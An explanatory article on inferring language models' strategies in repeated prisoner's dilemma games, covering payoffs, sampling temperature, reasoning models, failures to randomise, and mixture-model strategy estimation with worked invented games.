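# Inferring Strategies from Language Models' Moves in Repeated Games under Sampling Noise

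## Repeated games, named strategies and what a language model's moves consist of

In a repeated game, the same players play a game several times, and each sees the earlier results before moving again. Economists and biologists have long used such games to study cooperation. More recently, researchers have had the games played by large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They record the moves and try to work out which strategy the model follows. But a language model produces its text partly by random draws, so the same model in the same position may cooperate on one occasion and defect on another. Many of these games last only ten rounds, so moves that were largely due to chance can be mistaken for the product of a rule, or the reverse.

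### The game and its payoffs

The game is usually the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players decide simultaneously, without communicating, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Most experiments with language models use the points that the political scientist Robert Axelrod chose for his computer tournaments around 1980. Each cell lists the player's own points first.

| | Other player: C | Other player: D |
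|---|---|---|
| **Own move: C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Own move: D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

D earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it earns more in that round whatever the other player does. But if both players choose D, each gets 1 point, when they could have had 3 by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other averages 2.5 points a round, which is also less than 3.

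In a repeated game, a player who defects now can lose points later. Suppose the game ends after each round with probability w, and the other player cooperates until the first defection, then always defects. Steady cooperation earns 3 points a round over an expected 1/w rounds, or 3/w in all. Immediate defection earns 5 points, then 1 point in each of the expected (1 − w)/w remaining rounds. Cooperation does at least as well when 3/w ≥ 5 + (1 − w)/w, which simplifies to w ≤ 1/2. So even a purely selfish player should cooperate with this opponent if the game is at least as likely to continue as to stop. Game theorists call the prospect of further rounds the shadow of the future.

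If both players know in advance which round is last, the threat of future punishment can't deter defection in any round. In round ten of ten, nobody can punish a defection, so both players defect. Nothing that happens in round nine can then affect round ten, so both defect in round nine as well, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry explains, this argument, called backward induction, leaves constant defection as the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither player could gain by changing course at any point, including points that actual play never reaches.

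The argument requires each player to be sure that the other reasons in the same way, and to stay sure even after a long run of mutual cooperation, which such reasoning rules out. People do not behave as the argument predicts. They play long games of fixed length much as they play games of uncertain length, except near the end.

The language models tested so far have shown even less of an end effect. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, paired Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B with one another and with themselves. When the prompt specified "at least" ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout. When it specified exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game but never earlier, and the other four still never defected. Defecting in the last round requires no backward induction,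 because it gives the higher payoff whatever one expects the opponent to do. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well play differently.

### The named strategies

In game theory, a strategy is a rule that gives a move, or a probability of each move, for every possible history of both players' moves. Always-cooperate and always-defect ignore the history. Tit-for-tat opens with C, then copies the opponent's previous move. Win-stay-lose-shift also opens with C, then repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 points and switches if it earned 1 or 0, so it cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. Grim trigger cooperates until either player defects, then defects for the rest of the game.

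Most of these are memory-one strategies, which depend only on the previous round. Five numbers describe such a strategy completely: the probability of C in the opening round and after each of the four possible outcomes. Pal and colleagues code them as follows, with the player's own move first in each pair.

| Strategy | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
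| Always-cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always-defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grim trigger (either player) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers use the name "grim trigger" for two different rules. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) and *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024), only the opponent's defection triggers the punishment. The last row of the coding above says "either player" because the player's own D triggers it too. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017), a study of human players, also uses this second rule, so a grim trigger player cooperates only as long as both players always have.

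Both rules prescribe the same moves for a player who never makes a mistake, because such a player defects only after the opponent has. They can differ after an accidental D. If a grim trigger player defects by chance against an opponent who always cooperates, it returns to C and stays there under the opponent-only rule, but defects for the rest of the game under the either-player rule. Against a tit-for-tat opponent, the rules differ for only one round, because the opponent answers the accident with a D, which triggers the opponent-only rule as well. Even a difference of one round in ten can decide which label a record receives.

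The opponent-only rule does not fit into the five-number scheme because the right next move can depend on more than the previous round. After a round in which the player defected and the opponent cooperated, it depends on whether the defection was an accident or part of a punishment already under way.

Threshold strategies depend on the round number. In the plain form, the player cooperates until a fixed round and then defects to the end. Embrey and colleagues use a conditional form, in which a player with threshold m first defects in round m if both players have cooperated until then, and switches to defection sooner if either player defects before that round. This form includes always-defect (m = 1) and, when m is beyond the last round, the version of grim trigger that a defection by either player sets off.

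Threshold strategies show how backward induction works in practice. Against an opponent who will defect from round m, the best reply is to defect from round m − 1, which earns 5 points once before cooperation ends. People seem to learn these strategies slowly. In their own experiment and in data from five earlier ones, Embrey and colleagues found that people first had to learn to play thresholds at all, often after a period of switching back and forth. Once they had learned, their first defection gradually moved to earlier rounds. A late run of Ds is therefore worth considering as a candidate strategy, at least in people.

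### One round as a language model plays it

In the usual set-up a language model, unlike a human player, does not remember the game, so at the start of each round a program sends it a prompt, a piece of text containing the rules, the payoffs and the history. In the ten-round games of Pal and colleagues, the prompt also contains the length of the game, each side's choice and earnings in every earlier round, the number of the current round and a request for one letter. The letters are L and R instead of C and D, to avoid the dilemma's traditional wording.

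The model replies with text, and the program parses the reply by searching it for the move and storing that move as C or D. It does the same for the opponent, or computes the opponent's move if the opponent is a fixed rule such as tit-for-tat. It then calculates the points, adds the round to the history and builds the next prompt. A run is one complete game played this way from the first round, with fresh random draws.

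Experiments differ in what the model writes besides its move. Pal and colleagues allow a single character and no explanation, although they ran GPT-5 with its reasoning effort set to high, so that model worked through the problem before answering. Payne and Alloui-Cros ask for reasoning followed by a C or D. Fontana and colleagues ask for a small structured record with a field for the action, then one for the reason. Because a language model writes from beginning to end, a reason that comes after the move cannot have helped to produce it.

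Two features of this procedure affect any inference from the moves. First, the model's reply is partly random. How random it is depends partly on the sampling temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the distribution from which the model draws each piece of text. Because of this randomness, Fontana and colleagues played every game 100 times. Second, the next prompt includes the move the model happened to make. If the model defects by chance in round 6, the prompt for round 7 lists D as its choice without marking it as an accident, so a single chance move can shift all the moves after it.

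A model may also misread the history. Fontana and colleagues checked for this by asking their models questions during play, such as what a given player did in round 5 or how many points that player had so far. The models answered most types of question correctly 80 to 100 per cent of the time. Llama 2 did much worse at counting moves and points until the researchers wrote the totals into the prompt. Those models are old, but the check is still sensible because a D from a model that has miscounted the score is poor evidence of any strategy.

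### Two invented games

In each of two hypothetical runs, a language model plays ten rounds against a program that follows tit-for-tat. The prompt states the number of rounds but not the opponent's rule.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Game A, model** | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | D | D | D |
| **Game A, opponent** | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | D | D |
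| **Game B, model** | C | C | C | C | C | D | C | C | C | C |
| **Game B, opponent** | C | C | C | C | C | C | D | C | C | C |

In Game A the model ends with 28 points and the opponent with 23. In Game B both have 29. Cooperating in all ten rounds would have earned the model 30 points, and defecting only in round 10 would have earned it 32, the maximum possible against tit-for-tat in ten rounds. The model therefore scored less in both games than it would have by always cooperating. That alone does not show that the defections were accidents, since the model had no way to identify its opponent's strategy.

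Two explanations fit all ten of the model's moves in Game A. Most readers will see a threshold strategy, in which the model cooperates for seven rounds and switches to defection in round 8 to gain before the game ends. The same moves could also occur without any plan to defect late, if the model plays the either-player version of grim trigger and the D in round 8 was a chance draw. The rule then calls for D in rounds 9 and 10, so a single chance draw explains all three defections. This second explanation doesn't work under the opponent-only version, because the opponent had not yet defected when the model chose its move for round 9, and the rule would have called for C.

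Game B looks like the opposite case, a cooperative player with one slip. Always-cooperate with a chance D in round 6 fits the moves well, but tit-for-tat with the same chance D does not. A tit-for-tat player would have answered the opponent's D in round 7 with a D in round 8, and the two sides would have kept retaliating in turn, with the model defecting again in round 10. The model played C instead. The row is also consistent with a rule that calls for one defection in round 6, perhaps to test whether the opponent retaliates. Such a rule would be odd, but that is only weak evidence against it, since nobody knows the model's rules.

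### Stray, systematic and deliberate defection

Comparing these rival accounts requires more exact terms than "accident" and "plan". A stray defection is a D drawn by chance at a history where the model usually cooperates, and a systematic defection is a D that the model plays with high probability whenever it faces the same history. Some defections fit neither definition. When Pal and colleagues told GPT-5 that it had just defected against a cooperator, it cooperated in 27 of 50 trials, which is too close to half for a D at that point to count as either.

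A systematic defection is also deliberate if it changes as a payoff-seeking player's would when its consequences change. Suppose the model in Game A defects in round 8 nearly every time. If it does so just as reliably when the prompt announces twenty rounds, when it still has many rounds of cooperation to lose, the defection is systematic but hardly deliberate. If it cooperates in round 8 of the longer game and defects close to round 20, the case for calling the defection deliberate is much stronger, though a proper test needs more than one such change to the game.

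All three terms describe behaviour, so calling a defection deliberate does not imply that the model experiences anything or has an internal intention. Game theorists have sometimes distinguished mistaken from intended defections by what the player knows about its own errors, which a list of Cs and Ds does not show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one such model, by the economist Robert Sugden, in which players notice their own errors of execution and atone for them by cooperating more in later rounds.

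Under the definitions given here, whether a D is stray or systematic depends on the model's probability of defecting after that particular history, and a run passes through each of its histories only once. Round 8 of Game A follows seven rounds of mutual cooperation. A model that defects at that point in 95 of 100 fresh attempts could have produced the row of moves in the table, and so could a model that defects in 5 of 100.

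## Where the randomness in a model's moves comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. When the prompt allows only a one-letter reply, that one draw decides the move. When the model reasons first, thousands of draws may come before the letter, and the sampling temperature has a much less predictable effect on the move.

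### Temperature and a one-token move

Let z_C and z_D be the scores of the two letters. The software divides each score by the temperature T, raises e to the result, and rescales the values for all tokens so that they add up to 1. The rescaling changes the values for C and D by the same factor, so it drops out of their ratio, which is the odds of D against C:

odds of D at temperature T = e^(z_D/T) ÷ e^(z_C/T) = e^((z_D − z_C)/T)

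The logarithm of these odds is (z_D − z_C)/T. At temperature 1 it is just z_D − z_C, so

log-odds of D at temperature T = (log-odds of D at temperature 1) ÷ T

Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of choosing D at temperature 1. The odds are 1 to 19, and the log-odds are −2.94. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 changes the log-odds to −2.94 ÷ 0.7 = −4.21, a chance of about 1.5 per cent. The same calculation gives the other entries below.

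| Chance of D at T = 1 | At T = 0.1 | At T = 0.7 | At T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | practically 0 | 1.5% | 12% |
| 20% | practically 0 | 12% | 28% |
| 45% | 12% | 43% | 47% |
| 55% | 88% | 57% | 53% |

Lowering the temperature to 0.7 cuts a 5 per cent chance of defecting by more than two thirds but barely changes a 45 per cent chance. Even at 0.1, a model that started with a 45 per cent chance still defects about one time in eight.

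The rule assumes that the software can sample either letter, but many systems discard unlikely tokens before sampling. For example, a setting called top-p keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough for their probabilities to add up to at least p. If p is 0.99 and D has a probability of 0.005, D can never occur.

### Where chance defections fall

If a model has a 5 per cent chance of playing D in every round and its opponent cooperates as long as the model does, the model plays all ten rounds without defecting with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.6. About 40 per cent of its games therefore contain at least one stray defection. At temperature 0.7, the chance per round falls to 1.5 per cent and the share of such games to about 14 per cent. If the model also follows the either-player version of grim trigger, each of these games ends in an unbroken run of Ds, as Game A does.

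A real model is unlikely to have the same chance of defecting in every round. Suppose instead that the chance at temperature 1 is 45 per cent in round 8 and 5 per cent in each of the other nine rounds, as long as nobody has defected yet.

| | T = 1 | T = 0.7 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with at least one defection | 65% | 50% | 12% |
| Share of these in which the first defection comes in round 8 | 48% | 77% | practically all |

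Lowering the temperature to remove noise will reduce the number of defections, but nearly all that remain will start in round 8. That pattern closely resembles a threshold strategy, although this model cooperates in round 8 more than half the time.

Temperature can also change whether a defection (D) counts as stray or systematic. At temperature 1, a D with a 45 or 55 per cent chance is too close to even to count as either. At temperature 0.1, the 45 per cent chance falls to 12 per cent, which counts as stray, and the 55 per cent chance rises to 88 per cent, which counts as systematic. A claim that a model defects systematically should therefore include the temperature at which it holds.

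In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gives some direct evidence of how unevenly this randomness is spread. He varied the temperature of three open-weight models as they played a one-round game by answering with a single letter. He switched off top-p and similar cut-offs, collected 40 replies to each version of the prompt, and measured how often the less common of the two actions appeared. For Qwen3.8 27B, that action's average share was 28.9 per cent at temperature 1 and 9.3 per cent at temperature 0.25. If every version of the prompt had stood at 28.9 per cent at temperature 1, the rule above would predict only 2.7 per cent at 0.25. The actual average is higher because versions with a nearly even split keep much of their randomness at the lower temperature, while lopsided ones lose almost all of it.

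The models differ from one another just as much. At temperature 1, the less common action made up 36.1 per cent of replies for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and 4.5 per cent for Gemma 4 31B. A reader therefore cannot judge from the temperature alone how noisy a model's moves are. A tremble is a move that departs from the player's strategy by chance, and a statistical method that assumes one constant probability of a tremble is only an approximation.

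### Temperature zero

At temperature zero the software always takes the token with the highest score. This removes the random draw, but it also removes the information about how strong the preference was. A 51 per cent preference for D becomes 60 per cent at temperature 0.1, 98 per cent at 0.01 and a fixed move at zero, which is the same move a model with a 99 per cent preference makes.

At temperature zero, every game against an opponent who follows a fixed rule goes the same way. A hundred runs therefore contain no more information than one, and the model never has to respond to any other history. Temperature zero is still useful for comparing prompts. Foster used it this way, with one reply to each of twelve versions of a prompt that differed only in the letters for the actions and their order.

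Temperature zero does not guarantee the same reply every time either. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server that processes many users' requests together may group the additions differently when it is busy, and the scores for an identical prompt can then differ in their last digits. This rarely matters when one move is far ahead, but it can reverse the order of C and D when they are almost tied, and every later prompt in that game then contains a different history. According to a programmer's blog guide, *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), Anthropic has stated that temperature zero never guaranteed identical outputs from its models.

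An early finding about GPT-4 depends on the temperature setting. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had five models play ten-round games at temperature zero with one-token answers. In the prisoner's dilemma, one opponent defected in round 1 and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in round 1, then defected in every remaining round, and the researchers called it unforgiving.

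The nine Ds show only that D scored higher than C at nine successive histories. If D had a 99 per cent chance at each of them, GPT-4 would play the same nine Ds in 91 per cent of games at temperature 1. If the chance was 51 per cent, it would do so in about 0.2 per cent of games and cooperate again at least once in the rest. In both cases it would play nine Ds at temperature zero, though a reader would hardly call it unforgiving in the second.

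Akata and colleagues tested how robust the result was by changing the prompt. They reordered and relabelled the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, added cover stories and explicit goals, and made the game longer. GPT-4 remained unforgiving almost throughout. When they varied the labels and units, joint cooperation stayed at or below 10 per cent in all but two combinations, both of which used coins. This is fairly good evidence against a 51 per cent preference, because such a slight lead would probably have disappeared under more of these changes. These tests did not measure how often GPT-4 would have forgiven its opponent at an ordinary temperature.

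The result also depended on the information about the opponent in the prompt. When the prompt included a statement that the other player can make mistakes, GPT-4 did return to cooperating after the first defection. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) reported in the preprint of the study that it did so from round 3. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

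### When the model reasons first

Most leading models now write out some reasoning before they answer. By the time such a model reaches the final letter, the preceding text has usually settled the matter: after a paragraph that concludes in favour of defecting, D is nearly certain. The chance of D is then roughly the share of possible reasoning texts that end in favour of D,

P(D) = sum over all reasoning texts r of P(r) × P(D after r)

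where each P(D after r) is close to 0 or 1. The temperature still acts on every token, but it now changes which reasoning the model writes, and the rule for one-token moves no longer applies to the move as a whole.

An invented example shows how far off the one-token rule can be when applied to a model's final move. Say the model's reasoning can open with any of three words. The first has a 40 per cent chance at temperature 1 and starts an argument about the gain from defecting, which always ends in D. The other two have a 30 per cent chance each and start arguments about fairness and about retaliation, which always end in C. The model therefore defects 40 per cent of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0.1, the one-token rule would predict defection 1.7 per cent of the time, but the model would defect about 90 per cent of the time because the software would pick the most likely opening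 that often. At temperature zero the model would always defect, even though it usually cooperates at temperature 1.

Foster's replies from Claude Haiku 5.5 seem to be a real example of this. In his game the Column player chooses Left or Right, and he read 20 of Haiku's replies in that role, ten for each action. In all 20, Haiku calculated the equilibrium probability of each action, though not always correctly. In the ten replies that chose Right, it then argued that Right had the larger probability, and in the ten that chose Left, it argued that Left gave the two players more in total. The final choice followed the argument Haiku made in each reply, though Anthropic supplies only summaries of Haiku's reasoning, so the full arguments may have been messier.

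A model can therefore defect by chance even when it gives a sensible argument for defecting. If it argues for cooperation in 19 of 20 attempts at the same history, the one defection is a chance draw, even if its argument reads well.

Researchers often can't adjust the temperature of reasoning models. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 stopped accepting temperature and top-p in the same request, according to Anthropic's *Release Notes*. Claude Sonnet 5 now returns an error if a request sets either to anything but the default, according to the company's *Migration guide*. Foster had to run Haiku 5.5 at its default temperature because the service accepts no other setting.

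The developer Vincent Schmalbach, citing Google's guide, writes on his blog that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accept requests that set a temperature or top-p but ignore the values. A researcher could set the temperature to zero, get normal replies and unknowingly report a setting that had no effect.

For OpenAI, the available evidence comes from users. According to a table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on the company's forum, its reasoning models generally don't accept sampling settings, except for GPT-5.2 when its reasoning effort is "none". Foster ran the newer GPT-6 Luna at temperature 1 with reasoning on, but 1 is the usual default, so this does not show that other values would work. The best way to compare temperatures in a reasoning model is to run an open-weight model on one's own hardware.

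### Whether models can randomise on purpose

A strategy can itself involve chance, in which case game theorists call it a mixed strategy. A player might, for instance, forgive one defection in three, chosen at random, so that the opponent can't count on being forgiven. Two recent studies suggest that a model that defects in 30 of 100 runs after the same history usually hasn't adopted a mixed strategy, because models are very bad at producing a given mix of moves even when asked for one.

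Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, and made 100 separate requests for each probability. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" 45 per cent of the time, it did so 2 per cent of the time. It almost always answered "0" when the requested probability was below one half and "1" when it was above. Seven other models behaved the same way.

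Yang and Zhang suspected that the temperature was too low, so they raised it to 2, the highest value the service allowed, but the step remained. If the 2 per cent had come from a one-token draw at temperature 1, doubling the temperature should have raised it to about 12 per cent. The change made essentially no difference, which fits a model whose reasoning settles the answer before the final token.

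Foster repeated the test with newer models and larger samples. He used nine probabilities from 1 to 99 per cent. At each one, he collected 480 replies from the three open-weight models and 120 from each of three commercial models, Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each commercial model gave 960 replies at the eight probabilities other than 50 per cent, and a model that followed the instruction exactly would choose the less likely action in about 166 of them. With reasoning on, Haiku and Gemini never chose it and Luna chose it 6 times.

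One-token answers were less rigid in some models but not much more accurate. When Foster raised the temperature from 0.25 to 1.25, the share of replies in which Qwen3.8 chose the less likely action rose from 1.6 to 19.8 per cent, close to the 17.3 per cent that exact compliance would produce. But the randomness was not distributed as the instructions required. At every temperature, each open-weight model missed at least five of the nine target probabilities by more than chance would explain.

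Neither of these tasks had an opponent, so a model had no strategic reason to be unpredictable. Foster therefore also used asymmetric matching pennies, a game in which predictable play loses points. Row chooses Top or Bottom, and Column chooses Left or Right. The prizes are as follows, with Row's first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | ku, u | u, 2u |
| **Bottom** | u, 2u | 2u, u |

Here u is a base prize and k is a multiplier that Foster set to 2, 4 or 8. In equilibrium, each player mixes so that the other's two actions earn the same on average. If Column plays Left with probability q, Top earns Row an average of kqu + (1 − q)u and Bottom earns qu + 2(1 − q)u. These are equal when q = 1/k. The same calculation with Column's prizes, which do not depend on k, shows that Row should play Top half the time.

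With reasoning on and k at 8, the six models playing Row chose Top, the move that could win the big prize, in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies. In the 2001 experiment from which Foster took the game, 96 per cent of the human players did the same.

Haiku's play as Column came closer to equilibrium. It chose Left in 19.4 per cent of replies when k was 4 and 16.7 per cent when k was 8, where equilibrium requires 25 and 12.5 per cent. Haiku argued for one action or the other in these replies, and its near-equilibrium frequencies came from how often it made each argument. The moves alone could look like a slightly clumsy attempt to mix, but Foster read 20 replies and found none in which Haiku decided to randomise.

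Even an exact match with equilibrium can result from the experiment's design. When k is 2, both roles should choose each action half the time, and as Row each of the three commercial models chose Top in 49 to 50 per cent of replies. But in at least 348 of 360 replies, each model chose whichever action the prompt listed first. The shares were even because Foster listed Top first in half of the prompts. Experimenters in repeated games also shuffle labels and order, for good reasons. They should check whether a model's moves vary within one version of the prompt before they attribute the variation to chance or to a mixed strategy.

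In a repeated game the prompt also contains the model's own earlier moves, and both studies found that models adjust their answers to compensate for earlier ones. Yang and Zhang asked models for ten answers in one reply, each to be "1" with probability 15 per cent. Independent draws would produce exactly one "1" in about 35 per cent of replies and three or more in 18 per cent. Most of the five models produced exactly one "1" in nearly every reply, but Qwen 3 produced none in 98.8 per cent of replies.

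Foster got a similar result with separate decisions by showing each model a list of its previous choices. When told to choose each action half the time, Gemma 4 chose each exactly five times in all 48 of its ten-decision sequences. A fair coin would split evenly in about 12 of 48. A model deliberately defecting in roughly one round in ten might well produce exactly one D per game, as in Game B. That explanation is unlikely because the prompt in Game B included no such instruction, but Foster's result means that even a deliberate mix may not look like independent random draws.

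The models lack a source of randomness they can use deliberately. When Foster gave them a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1, the three commercial models chose the less likely action in 168 to 179 of 960 replies, about as often as instructed. In matching pennies, where nobody told the models to randomise, they used the tool less consistently. Haiku drew a number in nearly every decision and came close to equilibrium. Gemma 4 drew one in only 7 per cent of its decisions when k was 4 or 8, and as Row it still chose Top almost every time.

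Neither study used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the commercial models in Foster's experiment are the smaller and cheaper ones in their families. Still, without a tool of this kind, a 30 per cent defection rate is best read as a description of what the model does after a given history, rather than as a probability the model chose. With such a tool, the experimenter can more easily tell which it is by checking whether the model requested a number and then made the move assigned to that number.

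## Estimating strategy shares with a mixture model

A single record such as Game A fits several rules. Experimental economists have the same problem with human players and usually address it by analysing many games together. The strategy frequency estimation method (SFEM) takes a list of candidate strategies and estimates what share of the players uses each one. According to James Bland's textbook chapter *Application: Strategy Frequency Estimation*, Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette introduced it in a 2011 study of people playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. SFEM is a mixture model, meaning it treats the players as a mix of hidden groups, one for each strategy, and estimates the size of each group without knowing which player belongs to which group.

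### From moves to shares

The researcher supplies the list of strategies, and the method assumes that each player picks one and keeps to it. In every round the player makes the prescribed move with probability 1 − ε and the other move with probability ε. This ε is called the tremble probability, and in the basic version it is the same for all players, strategies and rounds. Without it, a single defection would rule out always-cooperate, because a strategy that never defects gives any record that contains one a probability of zero.

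Suppose a player makes T moves, and d of them differ from what a given strategy prescribes. This count of mismatches is the strategy's rule distance. The likelihood of the moves, meaning their probability if the player really uses that strategy, is

L = (1 − ε)^(T − d) × ε^d

Only the counts matter, as Bland points out, so a researcher can compute them once and discard the moves. This makes the estimation fast, but it also means the estimates don't depend on where the mismatches fall. Under always-cooperate, the three Ds that end Game A are as likely as three Ds scattered over the game.

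With ε at 0.05, each matching move multiplies the likelihood by 0.95 and each mismatch multiplies it by 0.05, so a mismatch instead of a match divides the likelihood by 19. The two invented games give the following values.

| Strategy | Game A: mismatches | Game A: likelihood | Game B: mismatches | Game B: likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 3 | 0.00009 | 1 | 0.032 |
| Always-defect | 7 | practically 0 | 9 | practically 0 |
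| Tit-for-tat | 2 | 0.0017 | 2 | 0.0017 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 2 | 0.0017 | 3 | 0.00009 |
| Grim trigger (either player) | 1 | 0.032 | 5 | practically 0 |

The move each strategy prescribes depends on the actual history, including the player's own accidental moves. In Game A, tit-for-tat prescribes C in rounds 8 and 9, because the opponent had just cooperated, and D in round 10. Of the player's three Ds, only those in rounds 8 and 9 are therefore mismatches. For grim trigger, only the D in round 8 is a mismatch.

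Nobody knows which strategy a player uses, so the method adds up the possibilities. If π₁, π₂ and so on are the shares of the strategies in the population, the probability of one player's record is

P = π₁L₁ + π₂L₂ + π₃L₃ + …

The probability of the whole data set is the product of these sums over all players. The computer searches for the shares and the ε that maximize this product, with the shares constrained to be non-negative and add up to one. It does this by maximizing the sum of the logarithms instead, because a product of so many small numbers would be too small to store.

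If all five strategies had a share of 20 per cent, the probability that Game A came from a grim trigger player would be 90 per cent, and the probability that Game B came from an always-cooperate player would be 95 per cent. When the shares are estimated from these two games alone, the best fit gives grim trigger and always-cooperate almost exactly half each. Tit-for-tat fits both games tolerably but gets a share of zero, because another strategy fits each game better. When ε is estimated as well, it is about 0.1, because grim trigger and always-cooperate together fail to match two of the 20 moves.

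A single rule may also have produced both games. Tit-for-tat and always-cooperate each fail to match four of the 20 moves. At ε = 0.2, the best-fitting value for both rules, the two games are about eight times less likely under either rule than under the half-and-half mixture. That is a small advantage for a model that can assign a different strategy to each game.

### What the shares depend on

The estimated shares depend most on which strategies are on the list. Suppose the researcher adds a threshold strategy that first defects in round 8. It fits Game A with no mismatches, which makes the game 19 times as likely as it is under grim trigger. The best fit is now half threshold and half always-cooperate, and the share of grim trigger drops from one half to zero even though the data are the same. A fair list would include every possible threshold, not just the one that happens to fit. In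 a ten-round game, the first defection could be planned for any round from 2 to 10, which gives nine thresholds, far too many to distinguish using two games.

A longer list needs more data, and researchers disagree about how long it should be. In *Playing Against the Machine*, an experiment with people and GPT-5.2, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) used six strategies: the five in the table and a milder trigger strategy that answers a defection with two rounds of D and then returns to C. They followed the design of an earlier study by Dvorak and Fehrler, which had estimated 24 strategies, but kept to the common ones because in short games a large set could fit the noise or include strategies that the data can't separate. They also tried lists with a random player and with a version of tit-for-tat that opens with D, and reported the list that fitted best after a penalty for extra strategies.

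Lists of this kind come from research on people and may not include the rule a machine uses. Anwar and Georgalos describe a 2026 study in which Kasberger and colleagues applied SFEM to Q-learning algorithms, simple programs that learn by trial and error which moves are rewarded. The algorithms rarely used grim trigger. They kept cooperation going with win-stay-lose-shift and with win-shift-lose-shift, a cycling rule that people hardly ever use. If the researchers had left win-shift-lose-shift off their list, SFEM would have had to count its users under other strategies, and the estimated tremble would probably have risen because of the poor fit.

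A large ε can therefore result from a strategy missing from the list as well as from a noisy player. A language model that follows an unlisted rule perfectly will appear to make random errors whenever its rule differs from the nearest one on the list. Adding the threshold strategy to the list lowers the best estimate of ε for Games A and B from about 0.1 to about 0.05.

Assuming one common tremble can also make classifications look much more certain than they should. Bland re-estimated the strategies in the 2011 data and printed the counts for the first few participants. One of them made 25 moves, of which 13 matched always-defect, 12 always-cooperate and 11 tit-for-tat, so no strategy on the list describes this person much better than a coin toss would. But in that part of the experiment, the estimated tremble was 6 per cent and the estimated share of always-defect was 83 per cent. With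 those values, the formula above gives a probability of more than 99 per cent that the participant belongs to the always-defect group. One extra matching move multiplies the odds by nearly 16, and the large share of always-defect raises them further.

In 2020 Bland extended the method to give each player a separate tremble probability. This barely changes the estimates for the 2011 data. The share of always-defect where cooperation paid least rises from 83 to 85 per cent, and the share of tit-for-tat where it paid most rises from 46 to 47 per cent. Assuming the same tremble probability for every player therefore did not distort the overall shares much, even if it makes the label on a particular player unreliable. The extension does not address the main difficulty with language models, which is that the chance of a stray move varies with the history as well as the player.

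Bland uses a Bayesian version of the estimation, which combines the data with a prior expectation that all six strategies are equally common. He notes that the prior pulls every share towards one sixth. Strategies that hardly anyone appears to use still receive about 2 per cent, so a share of that size is not a sign that anyone in the population uses the strategy.

Another difficulty is that the strategies listed so far are all pure, so each prescribes a definite move at every history. Some economists think people randomise. Anwar and Georgalos report that Breitmoser (2015) found that semi-grim strategies describe people's play well. A semi-grim player cooperates with the same probability after CD as after DC, the two cases where exactly one player defected in the previous round. If the list contains only pure strategies, the estimation has to represent this randomness as trembles or as differences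 between players.

On the other side, Anwar and Georgalos cite a cluster analysis by Heller and Tubul and work by Dal Bó and Fréchette as evidence that a few pure strategies account for most people. Researchers have also tried to avoid having to infer strategies at all. Bland names two experiments, by Romero and Rosokha (2018) and Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), as exceptions to the rule that strategies in these games can't be observed.

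Finally, the shares of different strategies can be estimated separately only if the strategies prescribe different moves at some point in the games. While both players cooperate, always-cooperate, tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift and both versions of grim trigger prescribe the same moves, so in a hundred games of unbroken cooperation, only their combined share affects the likelihood. The software will still print a separate share for each, but any other split of that total would fit equally well.

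An informative round provides less evidence when ε is higher. When ε is 3 per cent, a single mismatch divides a strategy's likelihood by 32. When ε is 16.5 per cent, a mismatch divides the likelihood by only 5, so a researcher needs about twice as many informative rounds to be equally certain.

### When the players are runs of one model

When the players are people, a 40 per cent share for tit-for-tat means that roughly two in five of them play tit-for-tat, and they would presumably play it again tomorrow. A hundred runs of one language model all come from a single player, so the same share means at most that 40 of the runs look like tit-for-tat.

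A single randomized rule can still look like a population of different types. Suppose a scripted opponent defects in rounds 3 and 6 of a ten-round game and cooperates in the rest. The model cooperates throughout, except that after each defection it has an even chance of defecting in the next round. In about a quarter of the runs it retaliates both times, exactly as tit-for-tat prescribes. In another quarter it never retaliates, as always-cooperate prescribes. In the remaining half it retaliates once, which differs from each strategy by one move.

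Fitting a mixture of always-cooperate and tit-for-tat to many such runs will give a share of one half for each strategy and an ε of about 5 per cent. No run follows either strategy, so the result describes the model wrongly even though it looks reasonable. Collecting more runs makes the estimates more precise but does not correct them.

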